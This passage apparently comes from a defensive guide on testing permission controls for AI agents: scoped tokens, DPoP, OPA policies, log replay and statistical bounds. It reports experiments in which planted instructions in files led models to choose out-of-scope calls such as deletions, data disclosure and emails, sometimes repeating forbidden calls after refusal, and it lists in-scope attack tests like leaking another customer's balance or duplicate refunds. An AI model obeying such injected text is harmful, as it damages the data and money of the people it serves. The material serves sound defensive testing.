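The company should refuse the agent's new requests before cancelling its queued jobs, because an agent that is still running may notice that a refund is missing from the queue and submit it again. The shutdown program also needs its own credentials for cancelling jobs, since the task's credentials should no longer work. If a refund is due within minutes, the company should contact the payment service before doing anything else.

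## Testing whether the restrictions hold

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separately measures whether the model chooses a call outside its task and whether a service carries out that call. A simpler test is to plant hostile text, run the agent and count how often something bad happens. But if nothing bad happens, that count doesn't show whether the policy blocked the call or the model never proposed it.

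### One request under four kinds of permission

Each run of the experiment has four steps:

1. The model gets a task, such as summarising report.txt, and asks to read the file.
2. The file comes back with a planted instruction, for example to delete report.txt. The model chooses its next call.
3. The test program records that call and freezes its action, resource and arguments.
4. The program submits the frozen call four times, restoring the files, calendars, mailboxes and payments to the same state before each attempt.

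The four attempts make the same call and differ only in their permissions. The first uses a valid but broad bearer token that doesn't limit the action or the resource. The second uses a token whose scope lists both. The third keeps that scope and adds a DPoP key, and in the fourth, OPA checks the same limits. If the model had chosen a new call each time, it might have tried a deletion under one condition and a harmless read under another, so part of any difference in the results would have been due to chance.

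Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios, in which the planted text tried to destroy data, disclose it, cause an outside effect such as an email, or gain more authority. Five small models went through each scenario ten times:

| Model | Calls chosen outside the task | Ran under the broad token | Harmful executions as a share of all valid decisions | Ran under the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 0 |
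| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 0 |
| Total | 2,054 | 1,649 | | 0 |

The other 405 calls failed even under the broad token, so their failure isn't evidence that the restricted tokens work. In one case, Llama 3.1's call named a calendar, "project-1", that the service couldn't find. Each of the three restricted tokens let through all 2,463 permitted calls that the models made after reading hostile text.

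The percentages depend heavily on the denominator. Mistral's 133 harmful executions are 10.4% of its decisions but 86% of the out-of-scope calls it chose. The 10.4% is low because Mistral usually did not follow the planted text, so the 86% is a better measure of how little the broad token restricted.

### Why the three restricted conditions tied

All three conditions enforced the same list of actions and resources, which Hagverdiyev had written by hand for each task. Any call outside the list counted as a violation, and a working check would refuse every such call, so Hagverdiyev treats the result of zero violations as expected. The experiment did not test deriving the list from a sentence, which Noyan's models had great difficulty with.

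Neither DPoP nor OPA reduced harmful actions beyond what scope alone achieved. Nobody stole a token in the main experiment, so DPoP's private key made no difference, and OPA only applied the same scope list in a separate program. A company that worries mainly about misled agents should therefore set the scope correctly before it adds either one. DPoP is still useful against token theft, and OPA for managing rules that a token can't carry.

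The restrictions contained the injections, but the models still obeyed the planted text. A misled model could put false statements in its answer without making any forbidden call. In an earlier pilot, a legitimate payment went out twice under a scoped token because the list limited what the agent could pay but not how often.

The harmful execution rates are also weak evidence about how current models behave. Hagverdiyev tried the same scenarios on two hosted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. After reading hostile text, neither chose an out-of-scope call in 253 and 234 valid decisions, respectively. The planted instructions were simple, and in RATION's tests, better ones still worked on strong models. Because neither hosted model chose an out-of-scope call, these runs did not test the restrictions. An ordinary attack test would have produced the same perfect score with the broad token.

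### The AgentDojo runs

Hagverdiyev also ran six AgentDojo tasks with Llama 3.2 3B, three about banking and three about looking up calendar entries. With planted text, the benchmark recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs under the broad token and in none of 24 under the scoped one. The agent completed its task in 5 of those runs under the broad token and 6 under the scoped one. Without planted text, it completed its task in only 9 of 24 runs under each token.

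The low completion rate weakens the comparison. 32 of the 96 runs ended because the model produced an invalid call, such as one with invented fields. In the refund task, the agent never got far enough to read the planted text, so the zero attacks recorded there are not evidence that the restrictions work. The runs confirm that the scope check works in a second environment, but judging the check's effect on useful work would require repeating them with a better model.

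### What agents do after a refusal

After each refusal in the main experiment, the model got one more decision. Qwen continued safely all 113 times, but Mistral did so in only 83 or 84 of 154 cases, depending on the condition. The remaining attempts included invalid output and repeats of the forbidden call, but none caused harm. A continuation counted as safe if the model made a permitted call that worked or chose to make no call, so an agent that gave up without summarising the report would also count.

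Refusing a call does little harm when the task didn't need it. In a small pilot, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) found that every attacked run with a recorded block still completed its legitimate task. The defence also blocked two harmless runs in which the task was the upload itself, and neither was completed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found higher task success with its policy system running, among airline and retail runs that contained a refusal. Perhaps the refusal stopped the agent from breaking a company rule and sent it back to the right procedure.

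### The delay that OPA added

The median round trip for a call was about 2 milliseconds with the broad token and 14 to 24 milliseconds with OPA, depending on the model. A task with 200 calls in sequence would take 2.4 to 4.4 seconds longer with OPA.

These times come from one local machine and exclude the time to issue tokens, so a company has to measure its own. DPoP itself doesn't make calls faster. Calls with DPoP took 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds, less than with the broad token, because the test service checked the scope first and refused forbidden calls without verifying their proofs. OPA's delay probably comes mostly from sending the request to another program, since the example output in Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* shows simple rules finishing in about a microsecond.

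### Testing the rules and replaying recorded calls

The support company can start its own acceptance test without a model. It first tests the rules, and OPA can read the cases from a data file:

```rego
test_decision[name] if {
    some name, c in data.cases
    authz.decision == c.expected with input as c.request
}
```

Each case has a name, a request and the expected answer, so the head of finance can review the list without knowing Rego. OPA's test command reports success even if it finds no tests, for example because of a misspelt name, unless the tester adds `--fail-on-empty`. A coverage report lists the lines that no test reached, but full coverage doesn't make a rule correct. Tests could have covered every line of InfoQ's rule about New York time, for example.

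Next, the company replays real calls through the new rules. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, OPA can record each request with its answer and the version of the rules. Replaying last month's requests produces a list of changed answers for somebody to review. The log may have gaps because OPA drops entries above a configured rate. If the company masks customer numbers in the log, the replay needs test values in their place, because the new rules will deny requests that lack a customer number.

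A new agent has no log, so testers can write down the correct calls for each task and submit those instead. *Permission Denied* (2026) does this under its strictest policy before interpreting any agent's results, because a policy may forbid something the task requires, and testers would then blame the agent for the failure. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, replayed AgentDojo's reference solutions through a gateway with two fixed rules. The gateway allowed every call for 91 of 97 tasks. It also stopped 88.9% of the attack goals that involved a side effect. They counted an attack as stopped if the gateway refused at least one of the listed calls, so a different sequence of calls might still have reached the same goal.

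The measured benefit of a policy engine also depends on the baseline. Across ten sets of invented requests, Ali and colleagues found that their engine prevented 6.2 percentage points more attacks than ordinary roles. Adding a rule to the roles that kept each customer organisation's data separate achieved most of that gain, reducing the engine's advantage to 2.3 points. A company should fix the obvious faults in its present system before comparing it with a new policy, or it may credit OPA with the effect of adding one missing rule.

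### A log-only trial

In a log-only trial, the policy engine evaluates live calls against the new rules, but the gateway doesn't enforce them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how AgentCore does this for a single rule while still enforcing the others. AgentCore counts the calls whose outcome the new rule would have changed, and AWS considers this count the key signal for deciding whether to enforce the rule.

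A count of zero can mislead because AgentCore compares each trial rule with the rules already in force. A narrow permission meant to replace a broad one will change nothing while the broad one still applies. The company could instead replay its logs without the broad rule. It could also switch the whole engine to log-only, but then none of the engine's rules could block anything, including those in force before the trial. AWS also warns that some evaluations may be incomplete and provides a separate count of them.

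The trial has to last long enough to include rare work. Two weeks in the middle of a month would miss the finance team's monthly export, and if the rules blocked it, nobody would find out until the export failed. Even a long trial can't show how agents will react to refusals, because no requests are refused during it. After the trial, the company might first enforce the rules for only a few employees.

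### Attacks that stay within the permission

An easy test is to request export_customers when the task authority omits that tool. Harder attacks use calls that the task allows. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* tested one policy against 22 labelled actions. The policy allowed all 14 legitimate actions and blocked all 6 prohibited ones, but it missed both of the remaining 2, which testers had chosen to exploit its blind spots. One underlying weakness was a rule that checked a message's destination but not its contents.

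For the support agent, the tests could include:

- an email to C-104's correct address that contains C-105's balance
- the same $200 refund proposed twice, once in sequence and once in parallel
- 5,000 permitted reads in one task
- an approved change to an invoice that somebody edits before the agent submits it, as in Santos-Grueiro's trials

Testers should submit these calls directly to the gateway, because a well-behaved model might not attempt them, and gaps in the policy would go unnoticed. They should then check the email service and the ledger, because a call logged as "denied" may still have taken effect. A second round, with a live model and an attacker who can revise the planted text, will find routes around the restrictions the testers didn't think of.

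### Stolen tokens and failed servers

Hagverdiyev's separate DPoP suite has eight cases, and the implementation passed them all. One is a valid call. The others use an action outside the scope, a stolen token without its key, the wrong key, a repeated proof, or a proof with the wrong method, address or token fingerprint. The support company should add tests for an expired token, a token from another task, and a valid proof with a changed request body. DPoP doesn't cover the request body, so the call with the changed body should fail because of the scope or because the gateway froze the request.

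Sending an identical request twice needs a separate test. Ali and colleagues' system rejects a credential copied from one request to a different one, but it would accept an exact repeat of a request, because its credentials don't expire and it doesn't record which ones it has already received.

The company then deliberately causes failures in its own servers, first in a test system. Testers stop OPA, delay its answer beyond the gateway's time limit, and make it return an empty reply, an unknown word or malformed data. The gateway should fail closed each time, refusing the call. All tests passed in Hagverdiyev's OPA suite, which had 4 calls to allow and 17 to deny. Hagverdiyev's service also refuses calls when OPA's decision is missing or malformed.

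Another test is to stop the authorization server. Agents with valid tokens should keep working until those tokens expire, and new tasks should fail without anyone falling back on an old broad token. When the server restarts, it should handle the surge of renewal requests. Testers should also stop the server while an agent is halfway through replacing C-104's invoice, then check that C-104 still has one.

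### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | needed calls that the policy refused ÷ all needed calls submitted |
| Unused permissions | unneeded calls that the policy would allow ÷ all unneeded calls submitted |
| Harmful executions | harmful calls that ran ÷ harmful calls that reached the gateway |
| Completed tasks | tasks with the correct final result ÷ tasks started |
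| Added delay | time per call with the restrictions − time for the same call without them |

Suppose testers run 60 ordinary support tasks that need 400 calls, and the policy refuses 12 of those calls. The rate of wrongful denials is 12 ÷ 400 = 3%. If the 12 refusals fall in 9 tasks, they affect 9 ÷ 60 = 15% of the tasks, which is closer to what employees will notice. Calls that the policy sends to a person need a separate count, since they are neither allowed nor refused.

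Some tasks will fail even when the policy refuses nothing. *AgentGuardian* (2026) counts these model failures separately from wrongful denials. Running the same tasks without the restrictions also helps separate the two. If the agent completes 50 of 60 tasks without the restrictions and 44 with them, the restrictions probably caused about six of the 16 failures.

Counting unused permissions is the check companies skip most often, because nothing goes wrong while the permissions stay unused. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions that 789 cloud applications held with those their code needed. Together, the applications held 538,390 permissions and needed 1,896. For an agent, the comparison also has to include the arguments it can pass to each tool, because it uses the same tool, read_invoice, whether it reads invoices for C-104 or for everyone.

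*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence on calls that no agent made. A program follows the correct solution to a task, stops at each step and sends the defence calls that the task doesn't need, such as the same payment to a different account. It weights each call by the harm the call could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person.

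Suppose the support company submits 20 unneeded reads with a weight of 1 each and 10 outside emails with a weight of 27 each, for a total weight of 290. If the policy allows five reads and one email, the weighted share allowed is (5 + 27) ÷ 290, or 11%. If it allows six reads and no email, the share is 6 ÷ 290, or 2%, even though the number of allowed calls is the same. The weights are a judgement, so the company should also keep the plain counts.

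In Ajar's tests on AgentDojo, two defences left almost the same weighted share of permissions open, but one completed 37 percentage points more tasks, so neither measure can replace the other. The company should set its limits for all five measures before the test, as Noyan did, because it is tempting to accept any result after seeing it.

### When no harmful call gets through

Suppose the testers submit 300 harmful calls and none of them runs. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each call has a chance p of getting through, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

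(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 in the bound 3 ÷ n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials the bound is about 1%, so one harmful call in a hundred could still get through. The approximation is slightly too high for small tests. *Physical AI* (2026) gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, where 3 ÷ n gives 15% and 6%.

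The trials have to be independent. OPA gives the same answer to the same request every time, so submitting one call 300 times counts as a single trial. Hagverdiyev's restricted tokens stopped 2,054 calls, but those calls came from repeated runs of 128 scenarios. Counting each scenario once gives a bound of 3 ÷ 128, or 2.3%, rather than 3 ÷ 2,054, or 0.15%. This bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the scenarios, which all needed an action or resource outside the list.

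*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. 520 clean trials barely help to distinguish a system that fails once in 1,000 attempts from one that fails once in 2,000, because the worse system would produce that result 77% as often as the better one. Skilled attackers provide more evidence per attempt. In Kaur's invented example, a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so a single failure by that team to break a system provides as much evidence as about 4,400 of those clean trials.

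Even a large test can't show that an agent makes the most harmful calls rarely enough. Showing that an agent deletes production backups less than once in 100,000 attempts would take about 300,000 independent trials without a deletion. The company can more easily make sure that no token the agent can obtain permits the deletion.
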